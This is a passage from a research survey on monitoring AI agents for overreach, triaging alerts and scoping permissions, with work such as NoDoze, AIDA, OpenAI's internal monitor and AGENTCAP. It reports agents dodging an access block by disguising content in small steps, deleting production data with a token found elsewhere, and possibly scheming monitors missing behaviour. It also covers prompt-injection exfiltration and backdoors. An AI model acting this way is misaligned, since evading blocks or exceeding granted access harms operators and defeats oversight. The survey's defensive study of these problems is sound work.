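A new agent has no past behaviour from which to build a baseline. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that current software for running agents does not maintain baselines across sessions, so even an old agent may have no usable history. The company could use a similar agent's baseline or run the new agent on test tasks first, although these may differ from what employees later ask for.

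### Detectors tested on conventional intrusions

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks whether the behaviour of each item in a provenance graph matches its identity, such as a program's name. A neural network represents each item's behaviour as a point, and training moves the points of items with the same identity closer together. For each identity, ProvAgent calculates a centre and the smallest radius that includes nearly all the harmless examples (98% in the best setting). It raises an alert if a new point falls outside its identity's radius or lies closer to the centre of another identity. For example, it would flag a program named nginx (a web server) that searches through files like find (a search tool).

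Yan and colleagues tested it on recordings of exercises in which attackers broke into computers that were also doing ordinary work. These are the results for one of the seven collections:

| Detector | Malicious items found, out of 118 | Harmless items flagged, out of 699,177 |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 4 | 0 |
| Orthrus | 8 | 0 |
| Flash | 22 | 32,082 |
| OCR-APT | 39 | 121,339 |
| ProvAgent | 71 | 6,574 |
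| Threatrace | 88 | 671,883 |
| MAGIC | 115 | 394,906 |

ProvAgent has a better balance than the other systems, but only about 1% of its alerts are correct. That result comes from the collection where it found the largest share of malicious items. In the other six collections, it found between 4% and 43% of them. These rates are less bad than they look, because an investigator may need only one good lead to uncover an attack. Many false alarms came from programs that behave alike at the kernel level. For example, mv, which moves files, and sleep, which only waits, make nearly identical requests to the operating system.

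Without a baseline for the particular computers, a language model can mistake routine activity for an attack. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined published reports by OCR-APT, which has a language model explain suspicious activity from general knowledge. The reports described vmstat and lsof, routine tools that show memory use and open files, as signs of an attacker exploring the system. In one collection, OCR-APT assigned only 3 of 16 known traces of attacks to the right stage.

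Their system, ANCHOR, gives the language model a baseline of normal activity on those computers. It also assesses each type of interaction separately, because starting a program is rarer than reading a file and could otherwise look suspicious every time. Overall, ANCHOR recovered more traces than earlier systems. Tests that removed one part at a time showed that the baselines contributed most to report quality.

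Both teams tested only on conventional intrusions, so their error rates may not carry over to AI agents. A program's name, such as "nginx", is a good guide to what it should do, but it is hard to predict an agent's next task from the name of its harness.

### Detectors tested on AI agents

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested their detector, TraceAegis, on two simulated AI agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that submits purchase requests. TraceAegis learns the usual order of tool calls from past traces. A language model then summarises the conditions for each step, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. The detector flags a run if the order of calls is new, or if the order is familiar but the content does not fit those conditions, as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

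In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on AI agents' tool calls from both normal and attacked sessions, so the detectors learned what attacks look like as well as what is normal.

| Detector | Abnormal or attacked runs caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic agent | 96.3% | 3.3% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, purchasing agent | 93.3% | 7.0% |
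| Zavrak, best neural network | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Zavrak, decision trees (XGBoost) | 92.7% | 7.1% |

TraceAegis depends heavily on its language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it wrongly flagged about 36% of the clinic agent's normal runs. At a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 anomalies that testers had planted in the work of an agent that looks for software flaws. In one anomaly, the agent wrote its report before checking its findings. However, all three agents follow a fairly fixed procedure, which makes steps in the wrong order easy to recognise. TraceAegis would probably make more errors when monitoring an office assistant with more varied work.

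Zavrak's experiments show that a detector can easily learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. The neural networks received either the full content of the calls or only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response. Zavrak measured how often a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give a result of 50%. With metadata alone, a detector reached 89.8% when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but only 64.0% on new tasks. The best neural network reached 91.7% on new tasks when it also had the content. A company that buys a detector should therefore ask whether the detector's published results come from tasks that were not in its training data.

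Even with the content, small changes were hard to detect. When attackers changed only a tool's input, such as a file path, the neural network caught 36.8% of 57 sessions. The overall results may also be too favourable. Every attack targeted one model while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detectors may have partly recognised that model's style.

Neither study measured how well a detector catches an agent that oversteps while trying to be helpful, such as by attaching an extra file. The anomalies came mostly from tampering or deliberately abnormal inputs, so the results provide little evidence about this kind of overreach.

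### When the events are identical

Suppose on Monday the employee asks the assistant to send the refund spreadsheet to the agency, which needs it to check some payments. On Tuesday, a planted sentence in a complaint makes the assistant send the same file to the same address. The mail system's log entries for the two emails are identical except for the date. A sceptic could argue that a compromised agent can always hide this way, because there is no anomaly to find.

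Canale and Soulis prove a version of this for a related problem, telling AI agents from ordinary automated scripts. They describe a program a by its behaviour β(a), such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections, and its identity ι(a), such as its name and the services it contacts. If a detector f uses only behaviour, then

β(a) = β(b) implies f(a) = f(b)

If a script behaves exactly like an AI agent, a detector that uses only behaviour must flag both or neither. In a test on one computer, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every script that behaved like an agent. A detector that also checked whether the program was contacting an AI service flagged none of these scripts and found all 12 artificial agents in most of the runs.

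The proof applies equally to a compromised agent and a legitimate one, so the sceptic is right about any monitor that receives identical information about both. The same assistant sent Monday's and Tuesday's emails to the same address, so identity does not help distinguish them. But events that look the same in the mail log may differ in a fuller record. An attacker who wants the spreadsheet sent somewhere else also has to change the address, which the monitor could detect.

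Information from outside the event can separate the two mails:

| Information | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Send the refund spreadsheet | Summarise the complaints |
| Source of the instruction | The employee | A customer's complaint |
| Approval | The finance manager approved the transfer | None on record |
| The agency's current task | Checking payments | Reviewing complaints |

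The company has to collect this information while it is available. For example, Canale and Soulis' detector could identify some AI services only from a record of recently contacted addresses, and that record lasted one to five minutes.

If the approval system was down when an agent acted, a missing approval is weak evidence of overreach. Brömme proposes that a monitor should then report the approval as unknown, and report it as unobserved only if the system was working and would have recorded it. This would keep gaps in the records from being mistaken for evidence of overreach, but the proposal comes without test results.

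A hidden backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, is harder to find. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that behavioural monitoring cannot detect a backdoor before the trigger appears, and that afterwards it cannot distinguish the response from intended behaviour without knowing the trigger. The second claim is too strong if the monitor also has the request, because sending bank details is outside a request for a summary. But if a compromised agent does exactly what its principal authorised, there is no overreach to detect, and the company may not learn of the compromise until the agent does something unauthorised.

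## Deciding which alerts to investigate first

A monitor that catches most overreach will also raise alerts about acceptable actions, and a company has a limited number of people to investigate alerts. Triage means deciding which alerts to investigate, in what order and how urgently. It is difficult with AI agents mainly because overreach is rare compared with ordinary actions.

### The arithmetic of rare events

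Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month, and 100 of these are overreach. The monitor detects 95% of the overreach and raises a false alarm on 0.4% of the other actions, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode on its staff's tool calls.

| | Overreach | Acceptable | Total | Share that is overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Alerts | 95 | 4,000 | 4,095 | 2.3% |
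| Alerts left after a check of their context | 86 | 200 | 286 | 30% |

The monitor rarely makes a mistake about any one action, but acceptable actions outnumber overreach by almost 10,000 to 1, so most of its alerts are false. If a share π of all actions is overreach, and the monitor flags a share d of the overreach and a share f of everything else, the share of alerts that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

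The last row of the table assumes that someone compares each alert with its context, such as the employee's request, and that this check keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. The check multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 18 (0.90/0.05), from about 1 real alert for every 42 false alarms to 1 for every 2.3.

*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that investigating one alert by hand takes 10 to 40 minutes. At 20 minutes each, 4,095 alerts would take 1,365 hours, or more than eight people working full time for the month. Investigating only the remaining 286 would take about 95 hours, but the company would miss about 14 cases of overreach instead of 5.

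The gain also depends on the context being new information. If the monitor had already read the request before raising the alert, reading it again would remove few false alarms.

Real alert queues can be much worse than this one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 studies of how companies filter and rank security alerts. It cites measurements from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a real attack.

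### Alert fatigue

People who see mostly false alarms start to assume every alert is false. Hassan and colleagues give the example of the retailer Target, which lost 40 million card records in 2013. Its security software had raised numerous alerts, but staff assumed they were false because they had seen so many similar false alarms.

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three measurements: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds what the organisation can tolerate. Analysts often cope by suppressing whole types of alert or reading only those the software rates severe, and an attacker can exploit both habits.

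*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a coding-agent guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. It argues that each referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes careless approval more likely. The paper's results come from modelling rather than studies of people, but they fit Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

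A company can slow down its own agents, which it can't do with outside attackers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that limit, the company must add reviewers, introduce delays or pause its less important agents.

### What each item of context changes

An alert can be true without being serious. If the office assistant tries to open the payroll files while summarising complaints, and the system refuses, the alert is almost certainly right but there is little damage to prevent. An alert about a possible leak of every customer's bank details may be only 10% likely to be true and still deserve attention first. It helps to ask separately how each item of context affects the likelihood that an alert is true and how serious it would be if it were.

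| Context | Is the alert true? | How serious or urgent is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Strong evidence: opening refund records is routine if the employee asked about refunds | Little effect |
| Authority granted | Strong evidence: a written rule or a recorded approval may settle the question | Little effect |
| Sensitivity of the data | Weak evidence, since most work with sensitive data is legitimate | Bank details can do far more harm than a price list |
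| Destination | An address unconnected with the task is suspicious | A colleague will probably delete a file on request, but a stranger may not |
| Reversibility | Little effect | Decides how much harm someone can still undo |
| Earlier alerts on the same agent | Supporting evidence, if investigators confirmed them | May reveal one continuing problem |
| Whether the action succeeded | Little effect, since a failed attempt can still be overreach | A refused call usually does no direct harm |

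Using earlier alerts to prioritize new ones needs the most care. Ndichu and colleagues describe a commercial method that adds up the risk attached to each user or computer and alerts an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Vendors report that this greatly reduces the number of alerts, but there is little independent evidence. With AI agents, the total would be misleading if forty employees shared one account. It could also include the monitor's mistakes, so an agent that had caused ten false alarms would look riskier than one that had caused none.

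Urgency depends on how soon the chance to prevent harm will disappear. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) ranks failures of AI agents by severity × probability × exposure, a method adapted from aerospace and other safety-critical industries, and sends the two highest severity levels to a person. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which deals with checking language models' answers, also takes into account whether a reviewer can still do anything and what the review costs. One way to combine these ideas is

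priority = p × H × r / t

where p is the probability that the alert is true, H the possible harm, r the share of that harm someone can still prevent, and t the time an investigation takes. An alert about a mail that a stranger has already read may have a high p and H but a low r. The company should still investigate it eventually, to warn its customers and fix the cause.

Considering factors besides risk may not always change the result much. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, when reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one measure as the method that included other factors. That method's advantage on another measure depended on assumptions about which errors a reviewer could act on.

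Ndichu and colleagues conclude that severity alone is a poor basis for ranking alerts, but that organisations without an inventory of their systems and users are unlikely to gain much from more advanced methods. Similarly, a company that has not recorded its employees' requests or labelled its sensitive files cannot fill in most of the table above.

### NoDoze and the rarity of an alert's history

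Ranking alerts by the rarity of their causal history goes back at least to NoDoze, which Hassan and colleagues built for conventional intrusions. In their main example, a front-desk worker downloads a malicious program, thinking it is a PDF reader. The program connects to other computers in the company and triggers an alert. The worker's computer slows down, so a technician runs a diagnostic tool, which connects to another machine and triggers a second alert. Both alerts report an unusual connection, and more than 100 other alerts arrive the same day.

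The events around them are very different. The malicious program came from a website that was rare in the company's records. It led a printing service to start a program that read and wrote many files, which had never happened there before. The technician's tool only ran routine health checks.

NoDoze builds a provenance graph for each alert, covering both what led to it and what followed from it, and divides the graph into paths of limited length. It then scores each path in three steps:

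1. For each event ε, such as a program writing to a network address, it calculates how often that source chose that destination:

 M(ε) = (times this exact event occurred) / (times the same source did the same thing to any destination)

2. It multiplies these values along the path to get a regularity score:

 RS = ∏ IN(sourceᵢ) × M(εᵢ) × OUT(destinationᵢ) × α

3. It subtracts the result from 1 to get the anomaly score, AS = 1 − RS.

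IN and OUT are weights between 0 and 1. For a program, IN is the share of days on which it had no new incoming connections, and OUT is the same share for outgoing connections. For files and addresses, the weights depend on the type and are low for executable files and known malicious addresses. The factor α corrects for the length of the path, because multiplying more fractions would otherwise make every long path look anomalous.

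Without the weights and α, a path of three events with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has a regularity of 0.1 and an anomaly score of 0.9. If the last event had never happened before, its probability would be 0 and the path would get the maximum score of 1, however ordinary the other events were. This scoring works well for a printing service, which should do much the same thing every day. An AI agent may do something new in many of its runs, so a company would have to group similar actions before counting them.

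Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 191 computers over five days. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, 50 of them from attacks the researchers had staged. With the threshold set low enough to keep all 50, NoDoze removed 84% of the false alarms. The researchers estimate this would save about 90 hours of work.

The researchers could choose that threshold because they knew which alerts were real, but a company would have to choose one in advance. Real attacks also made up 14% of the researchers' alerts, a far higher share than in most alert queues. If the same rates applied to the 4,095 alerts in the earlier example, 735 would remain and 13% of them would be real.

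Speed is another limitation. NoDoze handled 95% of the alerts within 200 seconds each, including the time to build the graph. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) notes that such methods can take over a minute per alert, while customers of security products may face tens of millions of alerts a day. The system it presents uses clustering and fast search instead.

Grouping alerts can also save analysts time. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, which groups alerts that follow similar events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It reduced analysts' workload by about 90%. But only 9 of the 87 studies in their review used real alerts from a security centre or evidence from daily operation, so most published results give little evidence of how well a method would work in a company.

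### Language models as investigators

NoDoze follows the same procedure for every alert, whereas a language model with access to the logs can decide what to look up next, as a human analyst would. Ndichu and colleagues cite a ten-month study of early, more limited use, in which 45 analysts used GPT-4 mostly to understand commands and to write or edit text, and made the important decisions themselves.

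In some tests, the model gets the evidence along with the task. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents from training courses for analysts and on 135 alerts, both real and false, that came with the relevant recording of network traffic. Recent models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did much better than earlier ones, especially on the more complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

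In a company, the investigator usually has to find the evidence first. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 under this condition, giving it only the alert and a set of search tools. The test used 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a company network, 225 of them related to the attack. It compared five common ways of organising the model's work, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

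The investigation records suggest some reasons. ReAct, a method that chooses each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. The model evidently took an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, when it may only have searched for the wrong thing. Two other methods had the model check its own verdict. Together they corrected 41 wrong verdicts and changed 211 right ones to wrong.

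Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among three roles, all played by language models:

- The Strategist searches the logs and commits to a verdict.
- The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
- The Judge decides, or sends the Strategist back for more evidence. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search was thorough enough.

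AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. It cost about 11 cents per alert, so screening the 4,095 alerts in the earlier example would cost about $450.

The alerts were easy to separate, which makes the result less impressive. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts (97.8%) and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have worked better than AIDA. In a second recorded attack, where only about 6% of the 337 alerts were real, AIDA caught 19 of 20.

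The three roles may not all be necessary either. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system while processing less than a fifth as much text. The other roles mainly reduced false alarms, from 9.1% of the escalated alerts to 2.0%. The choice of model mattered more than the extra roles. With the same three roles, Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9.3% of the attacks.

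An investigator also needs to keep track of what it has already found. In addition to a baseline of normal activity, Zheng and colleagues' system ANCHOR keeps a record of its findings. It adds only those it rates highly suspicious, so that a weak early guess does not bias the rest of the investigation. In one collection of recorded attacks, ANCHOR recovered 14 of 16 known traces, while the earlier system OCR-APT recovered 7 with the same language model. ANCHOR placed only 6 of the 16 in the right stage of the attack, so an analyst would still have to check its account. Investigating a day's records cost $0.67 for that collection and $1.31 for another.

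### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

These experiments all concern conventional intrusions. The largest published example of triage for AI agents is at OpenAI, as described in IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). After each session ends, a language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking as of March 2026) reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from auto mode's classifier. Within 30 minutes, the model assigns a category and a severity, and it sends suspicious cases to people for review. The system covers 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and most of the rest comes from unusual or local setups.

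Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff who were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, or at most one per 10,000 traces, which is few enough for people to examine each one properly.

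Some of the alerts were useful even though no harm had followed. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, such as disguising suspicious content and building it up in small steps that each looked innocent. It eventually switched to a permitted method. OpenAI investigated and found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. After OpenAI rewrote them, similar cases became less common but did not stop.

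People can also disagree about how serious a case is. In one session, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, but some outside readers thought the agent was really trying to stop the questions.

One of critics' two main objections to the system was that OpenAI was using its latest model to watch agents built on similar models. If those models ever began to scheme, the monitor might deliberately fail to report them. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to measure it, but thought the strongest models were still the best monitors for now. The researcher added that several monitors, including older models, check every trace, and that the main problem so far had been agents obsessed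 with completing their task, which gives a monitor little reason to cover for them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't fully resolve the concern, because much of what OpenAI knows about its agents' misbehaviour comes from the monitors, which could be leaving some of it out.

The other objection was that the monitor might miss cases. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, and other cases too. A critic replied that this was a low bar, because employees report what they happen to notice, and asked how the monitor would handle behaviour designed to evade it. The researcher answered that an agent would first have to plan the evasion, and that the monitor should catch this planning because current models seem unable to control what appears in their reasoning. OpenAI was also giving high priority to tests with models trained to hide their reasoning.

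That answer holds only as long as the reasoning stays readable and honest. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The low number of alerts therefore reduces the reviewers' workload, but it is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. People can also dismiss a real alert, as happened with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

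### Ranking five alerts

Suppose the office assistant's monitor raises five alerts in one afternoon, and each would take about the same time to investigate. Without context, the monitor ranks them by how unusual the action is and how much data it involves. With context, an investigator estimates the chance of overreach, scores the still-preventable harm from 0 to 100, and multiplies the two. The numbers are invented.

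| Alert | Rank without context | What the context adds | Chance × preventable harm | Rank with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 400 customer records | 1 | A manager approved an audit, and the records stayed inside the company | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 4 |
| Tried to open the payroll files | 2 | The task was a summary of complaints, but the system refused access | 90% × 5 = 4.5 | 3 |
| Mailed a file to a new outside address | 3 | The employee asked for it, and the file is a price list | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | 5 |
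| Mailed a spreadsheet to the agency | 4 | It contains bank details that nobody asked to send, but the agency may agree to delete it | 95% × 30 = 28.5 | 2 |
| Scheduled a daily email | 5 | Nobody asked for it, it will send the refund spreadsheet to a stranger, and the first copy goes out at 18:00 | 90% × 80 = 72 | 1 |

The scheduled email ranks last when context is ignored, because scheduling is common and no data has moved yet. But because no data has moved, the company can still prevent all of the harm by cancelling the email, which makes it the most urgent alert. An investigator who starts at 16:45, spends 20 minutes on each alert and follows the ranking without context would reach the email at 18:05, five minutes too late to cancel it.

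Context helps only if it is correct. Suppose the assistant got the idea for the daily email from a complaint in which an outsider wrote that the finance manager had approved daily reports to an auditor. The assistant copies this claim into the email's description. A language model doing triage reads the description and lowers the estimated chance of overreach from 90% to 3%. The refund spreadsheet has also lost its "contains bank details" label, so the model estimates the preventable harm at 5 instead of 80. The alert's score falls from 72 to 0.15, below the price list alert's score, and the most serious alert is ranked last again.

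The company can block the false approval by accepting approvals only from the system that records them, never from text the agent wrote or read. The lost label is harder to handle. Treating it as "unknown" and assuming the worst would put the email back at the top, along with every other unlabelled file, and a company with many such files would soon have as many urgent alerts as before. Tsegai and colleagues' results suggest that language models tend to make the opposite mistake by treating missing evidence as reassuring.

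An attacker can also manipulate the queue. Hassan and colleagues describe an employee who steals designs for unreleased apps and runs a script that deliberately sets off false alerts. Investigating the decoys would take about 1.6 hours, long enough for the thief to publish the designs. NoDoze ranked the real alert first because the company's records contained nothing like the theft, while the decoys ran ordinary programs. A patient attacker might instead repeat a rare action until it looked common. NoDoze slows this down by counting each event at most once a day on each computer, but Hassan and colleagues do not claim that it can detect attacks consisting only of normal-looking events. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the logs.

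A company could test whether its triage discards real cases by investigating a random sample of the dismissed alerts. In the earlier example, the context check dismisses about 3,800 alerts, of which fewer than ten are real, so a sample of 100 would have a 78% chance of containing no real cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a more efficient test, in which the company adds invented failures and replays of past near misses to the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. The company knows the right answer for each planted case, but the test can measure only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include.

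## Monitoring compared with withholding permissions

The company would have had no mailed spreadsheet to investigate if the office assistant had been unable to open it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, makes the general case for prevention: an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it evades oversight, whereas a monitor fails if an attacker finds one wording it misses. Written out in full, the argument has three premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

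1. An agent cannot misuse access it lacks.
2. A company can know beforehand what access a task needs.
3. An agent with only that access can do little harm.

If all three hold, a company should narrow its agents' permissions and has little reason to watch them.

### Access that an agent lacks

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested whether narrow credentials stop an agent that has already been compromised. Five small language models read text containing a planted instruction and then chose a tool call. Hagverdiyev submitted the same call with a broad credential and with three kinds of narrow credential, so differences in the results could not come from the models' choices.

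Across 128 scenarios, the models chose 2,054 calls outside their tasks. With the broad credential, 1,649 of these calls went through, and the others failed for unrelated reasons. Between 8.9% and 37.8% of each model's decisions with that credential ended in a harmful action. None of the 2,054 calls went through with the narrow credentials, which also didn't block any call that a task permitted.

The zero is nearly inevitable, because Hagverdiyev wrote the list of permitted actions and used it both to set the narrow credentials and to decide which calls were harmful. The models still attempted the harmful calls, which is more informative. A company that narrows permissions and ignores the refused calls may never learn that someone is attacking its agents.

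It is also hard to know what access an agent lacks. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describes an accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent working in a test environment encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. It found the token it needed in an unrelated place among the company's data. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data. Within nine seconds, the agent deleted much of the previous three months' data, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

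The first premise therefore holds only for access that an agent neither has nor can obtain. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that a system for issuing credentials can count only those it has issued, while the danger depends on everything the agent can reach. Alerts alone would not have helped PocketOS either, because nobody could have responded in nine seconds, but a guard that checked deletions might have helped.

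### Least privilege and capabilities

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. Its classic statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which also describes capabilities as unforgeable tickets. Capabilities were Hardy's preferred remedy for the confused deputy. Ordinary practice falls far short of the principle. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

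*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a company can limit an agent. For the complaint summary, the limits might be:

| Level | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | The complaint queue and the mail tool |
| Whether this step needs the tool | No mail until the agent has read the complaints |
| Arguments | This week's complaints, and only the agency's address |
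| Data returned | Complaints with account numbers removed |
| Delegation | A sub-agent may read complaints but not send mail |

With these limits, the assistant could not have opened the refund spreadsheet at call 4. It could not have read the customer records at call 2 either, so someone would have had to decide beforehand whether a summary needs them.

Capability-based authorisation puts such limits into practice by giving each task, or even each call, its own narrow grant that soon expires.

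### AGENTCAP

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, present a system that requires a capability for every tool call. It works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose, which must be on a list of permitted purposes.
2. A policy engine checks the call against fixed rules that the company has written.
3. If the call passes every check, the engine signs a token for that agent, session, action, resource and purpose. The token has an expiry time and a limited number of uses.
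4. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

In the sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already hold a token for reading the balance, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If a planted transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, the engine blocks the payment because the attacker's name appears only in untrusted text. Checking the declared purpose alone would not prevent this, since a manipulated model could give its purpose as paying a bill.

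The policy can also ban combinations of capabilities, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send messages outside the company. The engine refuses to issue any token that would complete a banned combination in the same session. But the ban covers only capabilities an agent holds at the same time, and whatever the agent has read stays in the model's input after the token expires. An agent might read the data, let that token expire, and then obtain one for sending mail. Parkinson and colleagues' design avoids this by treating a session as sensitive until the company discards everything the agent has read. This is safer, but it would also stop an agent from moving private code to a public project at its owner's request.

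AGENTCAP includes some monitoring of its own. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% whenever the engine refuses a call or the host system labels an action anomalous. Three such events in a row bring the score down to 0.27, and AGENTCAP then revokes all the agent's capabilities and isolates it.

The researchers built five small scenarios to test the mechanisms separately:

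| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Limiting access to the request | The agent received 4 of 8 capabilities and could still do everything the task required |
| Planted instructions | The agent finished its task, and AGENTCAP blocked all 3 malicious calls |
| Delegation to other agents, and confused deputies (two scenarios) | AGENTCAP rejected all 9 attempts to widen or reuse delegated access |
| Banned combinations | AGENTCAP blocked both |

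A simpler system limited only the lifetime and number of uses of each credential. In the scenario with planted instructions, it let eight calls through before the limit ran out. Expiry alone is weak protection against an agent that acts within seconds.

The larger tests used two existing collections of attacks, AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 cases):

| Collection and model | Successful attacks, without / with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without / with AGENTCAP |
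|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% / 5.1% | 73.6% / 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% / 0% | 75.7% / 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% / 8.6% | 74.1% / 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% / 0% | 73.0% / 69.9% |

Without an attack, AGENTCAP reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o needed a misleading reply but no tool call. Others used an argument the policy did not protect, or text that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

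These are strong results, but the researchers wrote the policies by hand after reading descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the system. A company does not know what its employees will request, so Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes the policy for each task, may be a fairer comparison for everyday use. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP, but agents completed only 59.6% of their tasks under attack. Its policies often blocked legitimate calls because the calls contained a value the model had not anticipated.

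### Can a company know what a task needs?

Noyan measured how well software can predict which permissions a request needs. The test used 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Compared with granting all 15, limiting agents to what their department might need removed 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by risk. Adding a small language model that read each request raised this to 84.4%.

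However, 23% of the 100 test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and precision to be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the predictions, only 11% of tasks lacked a needed permission, but 42% of tasks received one they did not need.

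Noyan also tested bans on combinations of permissions, assuming that an attacker had bypassed the language model and only the department limits remained. The bans reduced the risk-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in a banned pair, but failed because the department's agents held both and the ban removed one. Noyan therefore recommends applying such bans only when an agent tries to use the second permission. That requires a record of what the agent has already done, so this form of prevention depends on a sequence monitor.

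The same action can also be necessary for one request and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One skill summarises recent changes to a software project and sends a report to an outside address. Sending the report is fine if the user asked to share it, but not if the user wanted a summary on their own computer. *SkillScope* found that 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%) did something that a plausible request did not authorise or need.

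Sometimes nobody can know which permissions a task needs until the agent has started. Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding agent connected to GitHub. To summarise the open issues in one project, the agent needs two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. A narrower token would suit the summary, but if the user next asks the agent to fix a failing build, the agent has to read the code before anyone can tell which files it should change.

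They propose letting the agent start with little access and request more when needed. Read access lasts up to 60 minutes and write access up to 20. Every grant uses up part of a budget, and repeated requests use more of it. In their simulated example, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private projects one by one. It obtains eight before too little of the budget is left for another, and a ban on combinations stops it from publishing them. They have not yet tested the idea with real agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends that permissions change as a task evolves. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and Mao have a language model write short-lived grants that a fixed program then checks.

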